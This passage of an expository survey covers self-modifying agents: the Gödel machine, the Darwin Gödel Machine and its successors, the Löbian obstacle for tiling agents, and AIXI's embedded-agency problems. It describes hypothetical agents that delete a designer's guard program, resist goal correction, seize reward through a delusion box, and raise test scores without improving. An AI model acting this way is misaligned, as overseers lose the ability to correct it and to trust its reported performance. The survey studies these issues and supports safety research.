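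The guarantee also needs more than consistent axioms, because consistent axioms can be false. One of Schmidhuber's examples is an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 pm, when the shops close at 8.30. It can quickly prove that it should leave now and plan the route in detail later. If its axioms wrongly gave the closing time as 9.30, they would still be consistent, but the agent might prove that it should stay at home and plan the best route first. The theorem is best read as a claim about utility in the world that the axioms describe.

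An approved rewrite may change how the machine approves later rewrites, and Schmidhuber stresses that a proof of the target theorem covers those later changes too. The proof therefore requires reasoning about the rewritten machine's proofs, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. Fallenstein and Soares ran into this problem with agents very similar in design to the Gödel machine.

### Doubling the searcher's speed

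Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof concerns a rewrite that makes part of the searcher twice as fast. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward per 1,000 cycles and has a billion cycles left. Its searcher would take 200 million cycles to find a rewrite that doubles that rate. The machine could first double the searcher's speed, which would stop everything else for 10,000 cycles.

Without the faster searcher, the machine earns 200,000 units before the main rewrite and 1.6 million after it, or 1.8 million in total. With the faster searcher, it finds the main rewrite about 100 million cycles earlier and earns about 1.9 million in total. Installing the faster searcher reduces that total by only 20 units.

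As Schmidhuber notes, a proof technique only has to show which of these totals is larger, without calculating them. In this example, the faster searcher is worth installing if there is something left to find and the search would otherwise take more than 40,000 cycles. If nothing is left to find, installing it wastes 10 units.

A chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the main rewrite exists would justify the resources used. It is less clear where the machine would get this number. A searcher's findings are often the result of a fixed calculation, and ordinary probability theory gives such results a probability of 0 or 1. The designers would have to add axioms for uncertainty about them.

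The machine can mostly avoid the problem by giving the saved time to the solver. Suppose the solver and the searcher each get half of the cycles, and the solver's reward is proportional to its share. A searcher that is twice as fast can keep its old pace with a quarter of the cycles, which leaves three quarters for the solver. The solver then earns 1.5 units per 1,000 cycles instead of 1, and makes up the lost 10 units in 20,000 cycles. The faster searcher needs another 10,000 cycles at its old share to catch up on the work it missed during the installation. The proof now depends very little on what the searcher will find. Schmidhuber lists changing how the two programs share time as one of the simplest rewrites.

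### How long the search takes

The first such proof may take a very long time to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of time equal to its prior probability. If the programming language has ten instructions, each additional instruction in a technique makes that probability ten times smaller. A technique that needs *f* steps and has probability *P* finishes after roughly *f*/*P* steps. A technique with 15 instructions that runs for a million steps would finish after about 10<sup>21</sup> steps, which would take about 32,000 years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

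Schmidhuber proves that this searcher has the best possible order of complexity. The factor of 10<sup>15</sup> doesn't affect that order because it stays the same as problems get harder. Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI also has enormous hidden constants, and it can never remove them because its proof searcher is fixed. A Gödel machine can remove such constants if it proves that a shortcut works, but the slow searcher has to find the first shortcut. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems designers should supply as axioms to reduce this work.

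Orseau told Muehlhauser in 2013 that he found the Gödel machine "a very nice design" but had two complaints. One was that Schmidhuber hadn't formalised it enough for anyone to say whether and how it really works. This is partly fair. Schmidhuber's paper specifies the instructions for building proofs and gives a sample of most kinds of axiom, but it doesn't list a full set of axioms for any particular machine, so it contains no complete proof of a target theorem that a reader could check.

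Orseau also objected to the amount of computation required. The searcher resembles an older method by Leonid Levin, which tries programs in order of probability until one produces the desired result. In Orseau's view, the Gödel machine must also search for a proof about each candidate, which very roughly turns an exponential search into a double-exponential one. Proofs about improvements at some unknown future step would be harder still.

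The comparison seems too harsh on Schmidhuber's searcher. It runs one search over techniques that produce a rewrite and its proof together, so the search time is exponential in their combined length. If the rewrite takes 15 instructions and its proof another 15, the factor is 10<sup>30</sup>, compared with 10<sup>15</sup> for the rewrite alone. The search is still hopelessly slow, so the practical conclusion doesn't change. Orseau suggested limiting the machine to proofs that simulate the future up to some horizon, since these are easy to check and always finish. He added that the result would start to look like an approximation of AIXI.

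### Comparison with embedded agents

Like Orseau and Ring's agents, a Gödel machine stores its code where it can be changed. The designs differ in what can change the code and in what happens to the computer.

| | Gödel machine | Fully modifiable agent (2011) | Space-time-embedded agent (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the code | The machine, after a proof | The agent proposes a change and the environment decides | The environment, of which the agent is a part |
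| What runs the code | A computer with limited speed and memory | An infinitely fast computer outside the world | The environment |
| Whether the hardware can fail or improve | Not in the basic design, though Schmidhuber discusses both | No | Yes |
| What the theory optimises | Each choice between a rewrite and carrying on | Each action | The initial program |

The Gödel machine is more realistic than the 2011 agent about computing time but less realistic about outside interference. A space-embedded agent can predict that people will update its code, and in the 2012 paper Orseau and Ring make the stronger claim that a Gödel machine cannot make such predictions "even in principle".

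In Schmidhuber's equation for the state, the function *F* takes the environment as an argument and the state contains the code, so *F* could allow the environment to change any bit of the program. The hardware axioms rule this out. As Schmidhuber writes them, they describe how the storage other than the inputs *x* changes through the computer's own operations. A machine with these axioms therefore can't predict that a technician will replace its code tonight.

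Suppose there is a 10% chance that something outside a Gödel machine will overwrite its code before it earns any reward, and that it would otherwise earn 1,000 units. A guard program would reduce the risk to 1% but use 2% of the computing time, which would lower the reward by 2%. In reality, the guard raises the expected reward from 900 to 0.99 × 980, or about 970. Under the basic axioms the risk is zero, so the guard only lowers the reward from 1,000 to 980. The machine would never install the guard, and if its designers had installed one, the machine could prove that deleting it was an improvement.

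Designers could fix this by adding an axiom that gives the chance of an outside overwrite. The target theorem and the proof of global optimality would stay the same, since neither depends on sealed storage. Schmidhuber extends the design to computers that make random errors, and thinks this may be the most realistic version. One of his examples is a robot that dies if it falls off a cliff or runs out of fuel, so his machine can already reason about its own end. Orseau and Ring's claim is therefore true of the machine with its basic axioms but too strong as a statement of principle.

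If outsiders can write anywhere in the storage, they can also insert a false line into a proof or set *switchbit* directly, so the machine can no longer be certain that it changes only after a valid proof. Schmidhuber accepts that on unreliable hardware a theorem is true only with some probability. The designers must also know how likely interference is, or at least which possibilities to include. Orseau and Ring have the same difficulty with their prior *ρ*, which must describe a world that can alter the agent.

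They mention in a footnote that outsiders could submit new code to the machine through a special protocol, possibly with a proof that it raises expected utility. The machine would adopt the code if it could verify the proof. This might greatly speed up the slow search, because checking a proof is much quicker than finding one. Orseau and Ring call it a restricted form of external modification. It severely restricts anyone who wants to correct the machine's goals, because the proof must show that the new code is better by the machine's present utility function.

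In another footnote, Orseau and Ring write that the Gödel machine, as defined, can neither predict nor control the effects of its actions on its hardware. Schmidhuber, however, describes a machine with a 100-year life that spends its first 10 years building faster hardware. If it receives no reward while building and its reward is otherwise proportional to its speed, it gains overall when the new hardware is more than about 11% faster, since 90 × 1.11 is about 100. The example is hard to fit into his formal definition if the new parts replace the old ones, because *F* is fixed and would have to describe the replacement in advance. It fits easily if the machine builds a second computer, which would belong to the environment, and communicates with it through *y* and *x*.

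### Proofs don't protect the inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011) note that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. Schmidhuber's answer to a related question shows why. When asked whether the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises big rewards, he said it must first prove that the replacement is useful according to its present function. This requirement protects the utility function in the same way as the realistic value function of Everitt and colleagues.

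However, the reward is itself an input. If the axioms imply that reprogramming a sensor will produce the maximum reward in every later cycle, then a proof that the machine should do this is valid, even though the utility function is unchanged. Requiring a proof even makes the result more permanent. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting environments" in which the best policy is to repeat one pleasurable action as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A delusion box would make any environment uninteresting in this sense, unless the machine also had to defend itself.

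### Building one

Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on an implementation and described its state in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The design added a third program, a scheduler, to divide time between the solver and the searcher. The searcher could rewrite the scheduler too.

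He had also built Sleight, a system for running programs that can read and change their own code and variables while they run. It splits the computer's work into tiny blocks and lets a program inspect itself between any two of them. An average desktop computer of the time gave a program about 50 million such opportunities per second. A program in Sleight could easily cripple itself, but it couldn't crash the system underneath.

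Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still encoding a description of how the system operates inside a program the system runs, and he thought Löb's theorem might turn out to be an obstacle. He also wanted to see how well existing theorem provers would work. They are normally built to reason about things that stay the same during the proof, but a running program that contains the prover keeps changing. He wasn't too optimistic that someone could write an ultimate algorithm, start it and wait. He expected people would need to raise AI systems a little like children, with occasional tests and corrections.

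### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The systems now named after the Gödel machine rely on tests instead of proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation as elusive until powerful agents based on language models appeared. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a seemingly useful new testing tool can confuse a coding agent whose language model learned to work with a different setup. Better theorem provers would not solve this on their own, since nobody has axioms describing how a language model will react to a new tool.

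Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can change the code but not the model. Each round has four steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
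3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a test of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of problems in real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

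In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In another, the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, and one bad rewrite made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

The tests are noisy, and the best score among many agents is partly luck. The winning agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). Chance typically moves a score on 50 tasks by six or seven points. But most of the improvement seems real, because it carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was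 not used in its evolution. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

A benchmark score measures how well an agent codes now, while a target theorem compares the whole future after a rewrite with the whole future without it. Zhang and colleagues assume that better coding also makes an agent better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. Their system can recover from a bad rewrite because the parent stays in the archive. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine for a single life, in which fully testing one policy would take all the available time. In the 1990s he had built learners that undid any self-modification that hadn't led to faster reward, and he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory.

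In the new system, an agent proposes its successor, and a program it can't alter selects which agent runs next. This division of labour resembles Orseau and Ring's 2011 model more than Schmidhuber's.

### Successors

Several teams have changed how the search chooses the next agent to modify. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which has Schmidhuber among its authors, considers the performance of an agent's descendants as well as its own, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants average 55%. The method would prefer B. This restores some of the original idea, because a target theorem also accounts for a rewrite's later effects. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this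 descendant-based measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to replace the proof with a statistical estimate based on the descendants it has already produced.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also lists scores by Liu and colleagues of 78.3% on a set of that size and 93.3% on Polyglot, apparently for the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). These scores can't be used to rank the search methods, because the systems use different language models. SICA, a self-improving agent from about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks in 15 rounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main difference between SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine is that SICA explores only changes that bring an immediate gain.

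Other designs change how rewrites are tested. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) adds a second agent that reviews solutions before the full evaluation, and evolves the reviewer together with the coder. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. Such changes matter because any agent selected by a test score may find a way to raise the score without doing the task better, as a reward-seeker does with a delusion box. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated self-improvement could amplify the resulting faults with each generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

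The amount of code that an agent can change has also grown. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit their own procedure for making modifications. This is closer to Schmidhuber's design, whose optimality argument requires all of the software to be modifiable. For safety, however, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring systems with a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

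## Why a self-rewriting agent has trouble trusting its successor

A Gödel machine's proof must also cover the later rewrites that its new program makes, so the old program has to evaluate proofs that don't exist yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent's design "tiles" if the agent would not choose to change it in later versions of itself, so the design repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

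Fallenstein and Soares moved the problem into Orseau and Ring's model in 2014. An agent in that model can't assume, as AIXI does, that its future self will pursue the same goal.

### A suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares reduce the model to a single choice. The agent makes one observation *o* and takes one action *a*, which includes both what it does in the world and the program that will act next. Keeping the present program is therefore also an action, and needs as much justification as a rewrite. A function *EU*(*o*, *a*) gives the expected utility of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent never has to calculate this function, but it needs a definition precise enough to prove things about.

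The agent starts with a fallback policy, which could be as simple as doing nothing. It then chooses in three steps:

1. A program called the suggester proposes an action *a*, along with a proof that *EU*(*o*, *a*) is at least as high as the expected utility of the fallback action.
2. A verifier checks the proof in a formal theory *T*, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

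As long as the theorems of *T* are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, even if the suggester is incompetent or hostile, so nobody has to trust the suggester. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The probable benefit comes from the suggester, while the verifier guards against destruction.

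The design is close to a Gödel machine, although Schmidhuber's target theorem requires a strict improvement and this design accepts a tie. It is also less ambitious than a utility maximiser, since it accepts any action at least as good as the fallback. In 2019, *Embedded Agency* counted this as a weakness of the whole line of work, because the results covered only agents that aim for some threshold.

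### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose that action *a* installs a new agent, which has its own suggester, verifier and fallback. The old agent can approve *a* if it can prove three things:

1. The expected utility of *a* is the average value of what the new agent will do, taken over everything it might observe next. The average includes a term for the chance that the new agent stops working as an observer and actor altogether, for instance because something wrecks its computer.
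2. If the new agent always took its own fallback action, that average would be at least as high as the value of the old fallback.
3. Whatever it observes, the new agent does at least as well as its own fallback.

For example, suppose the old fallback is worth 0.50. The new agent has a 10% chance of breaking down, an outcome worth 0.2, and its fallback is worth 0.56 if it doesn't break down. Following the new fallback is then worth 0.02 + 0.504 = 0.524, so the second condition holds. But if a false proof led the new agent to take an action worth 0.1 instead, the total would be 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11. The rewrite is therefore safe only if the third condition also holds.

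The argument for the third condition seems easy. The new agent either takes its fallback action, which can't be worse than itself, or takes an action that it has proved to be at least as good. This is the argument that persuaded the programmers to build the first agent. To repeat it inside *T*, the old agent needs a principle that the programmers used without comment, which is that whatever the new verifier's theory *T′* proves is true:

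$$T \vdash \forall n\,\big(\Box_{T'}\,\varphi(n)\rightarrow\varphi(n)\big)$$

The box means "there is a proof in *T′* of", and *φ* can be any statement about a number *n*, which here encodes an observation and an action.

The agent needs the principle because it has to accept the successor's proofs in advance, for observations that haven't happened. If it already had a proof, it could follow the proof line by line and reach the conclusion itself. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of advance trust Vingean reflection, in which the agent relies on its future self to pursue its goals without being able to predict exactly what that self will do.

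### What Gödel and Löb rule out

The obvious choice is to let the successor use the same theory, so that *T′* = *T*, but including the principle then makes *T* inconsistent. When *φ* is the statement "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 isn't 1, this amounts to saying that *T* never proves a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so its verifier would pass any action.

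Restricting the principle to the statements the agent cares about does not work either, because of Löb's theorem (1955). *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the theorem in a modern form: if a theory proves "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*", it already proves *φ*. Gödel's theorem is the special case where *φ* is a contradiction.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *T* proves "if *φ* is provable in *T*, then *φ*", and add to *T* the assumption that *φ* is false. The enlarged theory proves that *T* doesn't prove *φ*. This is equivalent to proving that the added assumption causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that *φ* is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so *T* proves *φ*.

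Here *φ* is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the new fallback. If *T* contained the principle for this *φ*, it would prove *φ* for every action, so the new fallback would be the worst possible policy. If *T* is plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, it lacks the principle, so the proof of the third condition fails. The agent then can't approve even a clearly harmless successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

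Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect). FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let *φ* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *φ* has a proof, each program eventually finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates, which makes *φ* true. So "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*" is itself provable, and by Löb's theorem two FairBots do cooperate. This principle is harmless here because finding the proof causes the programs to cooperate, whereas a successor's proof that some action is good doesn't make the action good.

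### The button that nobody presses

Finding a proof can even make the predicted event less likely. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, which is its fallback, or wait, which leaves its code and situation unchanged. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth.

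Suppose the agent accepts that anything its future self proves is true. It can then reason as follows:

1. At the next step I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I press it, the goal is achieved.
3. If I wait, I will have found a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so the button will still get pressed eventually.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can wait now.

The agent waits, and at the next step it is in the same situation, reasons in the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Each proof that waiting is fine depends on a later proof that waiting is fine, without end, and no step in the series involves pressing the button. A deadline would prevent this, since at the last step the agent could succeed only by pressing the button.

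An agent that uses ZFC can't take the third step, because that step needs the missing principle. It finds no proof in favour of waiting, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and they warn that a remedy for the obstacle must not bring back the paradox. Paul Christiano and colleagues had tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities, but Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in their system.

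### Seven rewrites, or any number

The simplest partial solution gives each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ZFC, and let each *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> be *T*<sub>*n*</sub> with the added axiom that whatever *T*<sub>*n*</sub> proves is true. An agent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>5</sub>, and so on down to *T*<sub>0</sub>. The theories are all consistent if certain very large infinite sets exist, which logicians usually assume anyway to show that ZFC is consistent. But after seven rewrites the agent uses *T*<sub>0</sub>, and the argument can't justify another rewrite. Starting with a higher theory allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

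A better solution, from a technical report by Fallenstein, uses an infinite sequence of theories. Each theory proves only true things, and *T*<sub>*n*</sub> contains the trust principle for *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, so the agent never runs out of successors. But the principle covers only statements of the form "for every *ℓ*, ...", where a computer can check each case. If the environment is computable, one such statement is "for every *ℓ*, the AI does not destroy the world up to time *ℓ*".

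The restriction works because a false statement of this kind has a counterexample that a finite calculation can find. If *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> proved such a false statement, it could also carry out the calculation and prove the opposite, so it would be inconsistent. To trust these statements, an agent needs to know only that the next theory is consistent. No finite wait can refute "The button gets pressed eventually", so the principle doesn't cover it, and the agent can't use the principle to justify endless delay.

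Claims about expected utility don't at first seem to have the required form. Fallenstein and Soares put them in that form by giving each future step a weight, as Orseau and Ring do, so that the weights have a finite sum. The claim that a rewrite is at least as good as the fallback then means that, at every future step, the rewrite's highest possible final total is at least what the fallback has already earned. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a rewrite earning 0.5 per step is wrongly proved to be at least as good as a fallback earning 0.6. After four steps, the rewrite has 0.469 and can gain at most another 0.063, for a total of 0.531. The fallback already has 0.563, so the claim has failed.

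Fallenstein and Soares only sketch the theorem that follows from this. Their model also reduces everything that could go wrong with the agent's hardware to one probability and one value, and the proof assumes that the agent knows enough about both. They establish that a proof-based agent can keep approving successors indefinitely for a goal with a finite sum of weights, the kind of goal that most of the theories discussed so far assume.

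In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver suggested another early response, letting the agent rewrite less of itself. If the new program may think but not act, the old program can consider each of its judgements as it comes instead of endorsing them all in advance. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, this would mean that the agent may replace its untrusted suggester but never its verifier. Such an agent can become much better at finding proofs, though it can never adopt a better way of checking them. Weaver's other proposal replaces truth with a weaker notion, "assertibility", which an agent can apply to its own reasoning without contradiction.

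### The same obstacle in a Gödel machine

In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. They argue that it meets the obstacle in two places, one of which is that it can't approve a new Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same theory, because it can't prove that theory consistent. It could accept successors with weaker theories, but that brings back the countdown.

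The second difficulty affects even rewrites that contain no proof checker. The machine must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, which includes making any rewrite its current searcher would find later. But the machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If it is, the searcher might find a bogus proof in favour of any program, including the best possible one. Carrying on might therefore be as good as the rewrite, so the machine can't prove that the rewrite is better.

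This is a good argument against a general procedure for approving rewrites, but it doesn't show that a Gödel machine can never rewrite itself. Suppose the axioms say that no program can earn more than 3 units of reward per cycle, and a rewrite would earn 3 in every future cycle. Continuing to run the current code would earn 1 in the next cycle and at most 3 in each cycle after that, whatever the searcher found. The machine can prove that the rewrite is better without proving or assuming its own consistency.

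Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof, doubling the searcher's speed, is more vulnerable to this problem. Finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine has no general proof that they will be. Giving the saved time to the solver also largely avoids the problem, because the later rewrites are then nearly the same with or without the speedup.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. But the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful, and these may include the most ordinary ones.

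### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore avoid the obstacle if it only has to believe that its successor's conclusions are likely to be true.

The clearest positive result concerns belief. Logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet, and improves them as it computes for longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) includes a self-trust theorem for this method. Suppose the reasoner now gives a probability of 0.3 to the event that, after more computing, it will consider some statement more than 90% likely. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to that event happening and the statement also being true. The theorem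 holds only in the limit, and it blurs the 90% threshold slightly because a sharp version would be false. It also doesn't cover whether the later reasoner will act well.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose actions by maximising expected utility. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. One version of the theory chooses a whole policy at once. It is easy to prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled every future action in advance isn't really trusting anyone.

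The other version chooses one action at a time, and can make choices that it would want to rewrite itself to avoid. In one of their examples, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that its other press is green, pressing green has an expected value of $2 and pressing red $4, so it presses red. A rewrite that forced it to press green both times would be worth $10, so it would want to modify itself.

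Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They also assume that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent knows its own decision rule. They then prove that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, even though it doesn't know which actions it will take later. The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows how much its best later action will be worth, or overestimates it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

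An undated note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most *ε*, then a self-modifying action can look better than the alternatives by at most *ε*. This bound holds because the original proof uses the assumption only once and every other step is exact. The note also argues that, under several further conditions, a learning agent's error shrinks to zero on average. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) mention Garrabrant's idea of letting different instances of the agent communicate in order to coordinate.

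The theorem's deeper gap is that the agent must calculate expectations about its own expectations, which requires a probability distribution that can describe itself. Demski and colleagues suggest building this distribution on Christiano's system, in which Fallenstein found the procrastination paradox. They prefer logical induction in the long run, but its early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and they only conjecture that it allows a good tiling theorem.

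### Tests instead of proofs

Most current systems that rewrite themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use a testing program to decide which new versions to accept. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such program can always reach a verdict and accept all improvements and nothing else.

A program counts as successful here if it halts and outputs 1, and the agent starts with a program that outputs 0. For any gate, meaning a test that accepts or rejects proposed replacements, there is a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help if its error rate must be at most one third, because another program could try every sequence of tosses and compute the exact chance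 of acceptance. Asking only for some improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the list can contain a similar candidate. A computer has checked the proofs for fixed gates and for searches.

A proof-based agent with a sound theory never accepts a bad rewrite, but neither does a gate that rejects everything, so the theorem is weaker than it may sound. Both miss improvements. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the improvements that a proof-based agent misses include successors with the same design as the agent.

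Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting what the gate measures. If there are finitely many proposals and the gate runs each for a fixed time, it can find one that improves the score during that time whenever one exists. But the agent may get worse overall. Suppose the test covers the first 100 steps, and each new version earns 1 unit more during the test and 5 units less afterwards. After 20 accepted updates, the test score has risen by 20 and the total score has fallen by 80.

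*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar compromise for self-improving language models. It accepts that an agent can't fully certify its successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. The time limit removes the logical difficulty because a finite run can be checked, but the agent has no assurance about what its successor does afterward.

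## Later models of embedded agents and what has been proved about them

Agents that act on proofs can reason about their successors, but the theory of these agents does not cover learning. AIXI can learn about any computable world but does not model its own program. Researchers who want agents with both abilities have mostly started from AIXI, and they disagreed at first about how badly an agent performs if it is part of the world but assumes it is not.

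### Rob's registers and the anvil

In 2014 Soares described a game that AIXI can't win when it runs on a robot inside the game. The robot, Rob, has cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to swap, but it can't simulate Rob's program to find out whether Rob will give up its cargo. Omega therefore looks at the first eight registers of Rob's memory and drops its own cargo only if they hold a simple program that will obviously drop Rob's cargo on the next turn.

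A short hard-coded program wins the $100, but the time-bounded version of AIXI never does, however large its computer and however often it plays. This version controls only its output register, and Omega pays only if it sees a change in the other registers.

Reading code doesn't make Omega unfair, because Omega doesn't single out AIXI, and writing to its own registers is just another action a robot can take. Connecting AIXI's output to those registers would not fully fix the problem, because AIXI would still plan as if it will make every later choice itself. The same mistake made the dualist planner accept the Simpleton Gambit too readily.

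The better-known complaint is that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI can predict what a sensor pointed at its memory will show, but that none of its hypotheses allows damage to that memory to change its behavior. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent can still foresee losing its sensors and limbs. Hutter suggested having a person watch AIXI and reward or punish its decisions, so that its reward falls as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. He also noted that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly, so this precedent supports his reward proposal more than it supports dualism.

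These replies work for damage that reduces the agent's reward, but less well for damage that changes its choices. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose half of the robot's moves in a radioactive room misfire and earn 0, while proper moves there earn 1 and work in a safe room always earns 0.7. In AIXI's records, proper moves in the radioactive room have earned 1 every time, so it plans to move properly, goes back in, and averages 0.5.

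Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI would destroy itself, until they noticed that they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after something has interfered with its actions. Under one definition, AIXI accepts the recorded actions as its own. Under the other, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, the agent works out at every step what it would have chosen throughout its history and attributes any difference from the recorded actions to the environment. The hardened robot sees that it intended a proper move every time but got 1 only half the time, so it stays in the safe room.

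Orseau and Ring used this calculation to detect forged memories, and it has a similar weakness because the agent must reproduce its past choices exactly. A real program could only approximate AIXI, so after an upgrade it might disagree with its earlier choices and wrongly conclude that something had tampered with them.

A dualist agent can therefore learn to protect its body, and the hardened version can also learn to avoid interference with its actions. Neither can deliberately change its own program or represent the computer that runs it.

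### Reflective oracles

Part of the difficulty is computing power. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that the worlds AIXI considers can't contain anything as powerful as AIXI. If two AIXIs were in one room, each one's prior would leave out the other. Letting them consider more worlds would make their planning need more computing power too, so they would again be more powerful than anything in the worlds they considered.

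Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way out. A reflective oracle is a device that any program can consult about any other program, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A question names a program *T*, an input *x*, a possible output *α* and a number *p*, and asks whether *T* outputs *α* with a probability above *p*. The oracle has a probability *q*<sub>*α*</sub> in mind for each output, and its chance of answering "yes" is

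$$O_\alpha(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<q_\alpha\\ 0 & \text{if } p>q_\alpha\\ \text{anything from 0 to 1} & \text{if } p=q_\alpha\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad q_\alpha\ge \lambda_T(\alpha\mid x),\quad \sum_\alpha q_\alpha=1$$

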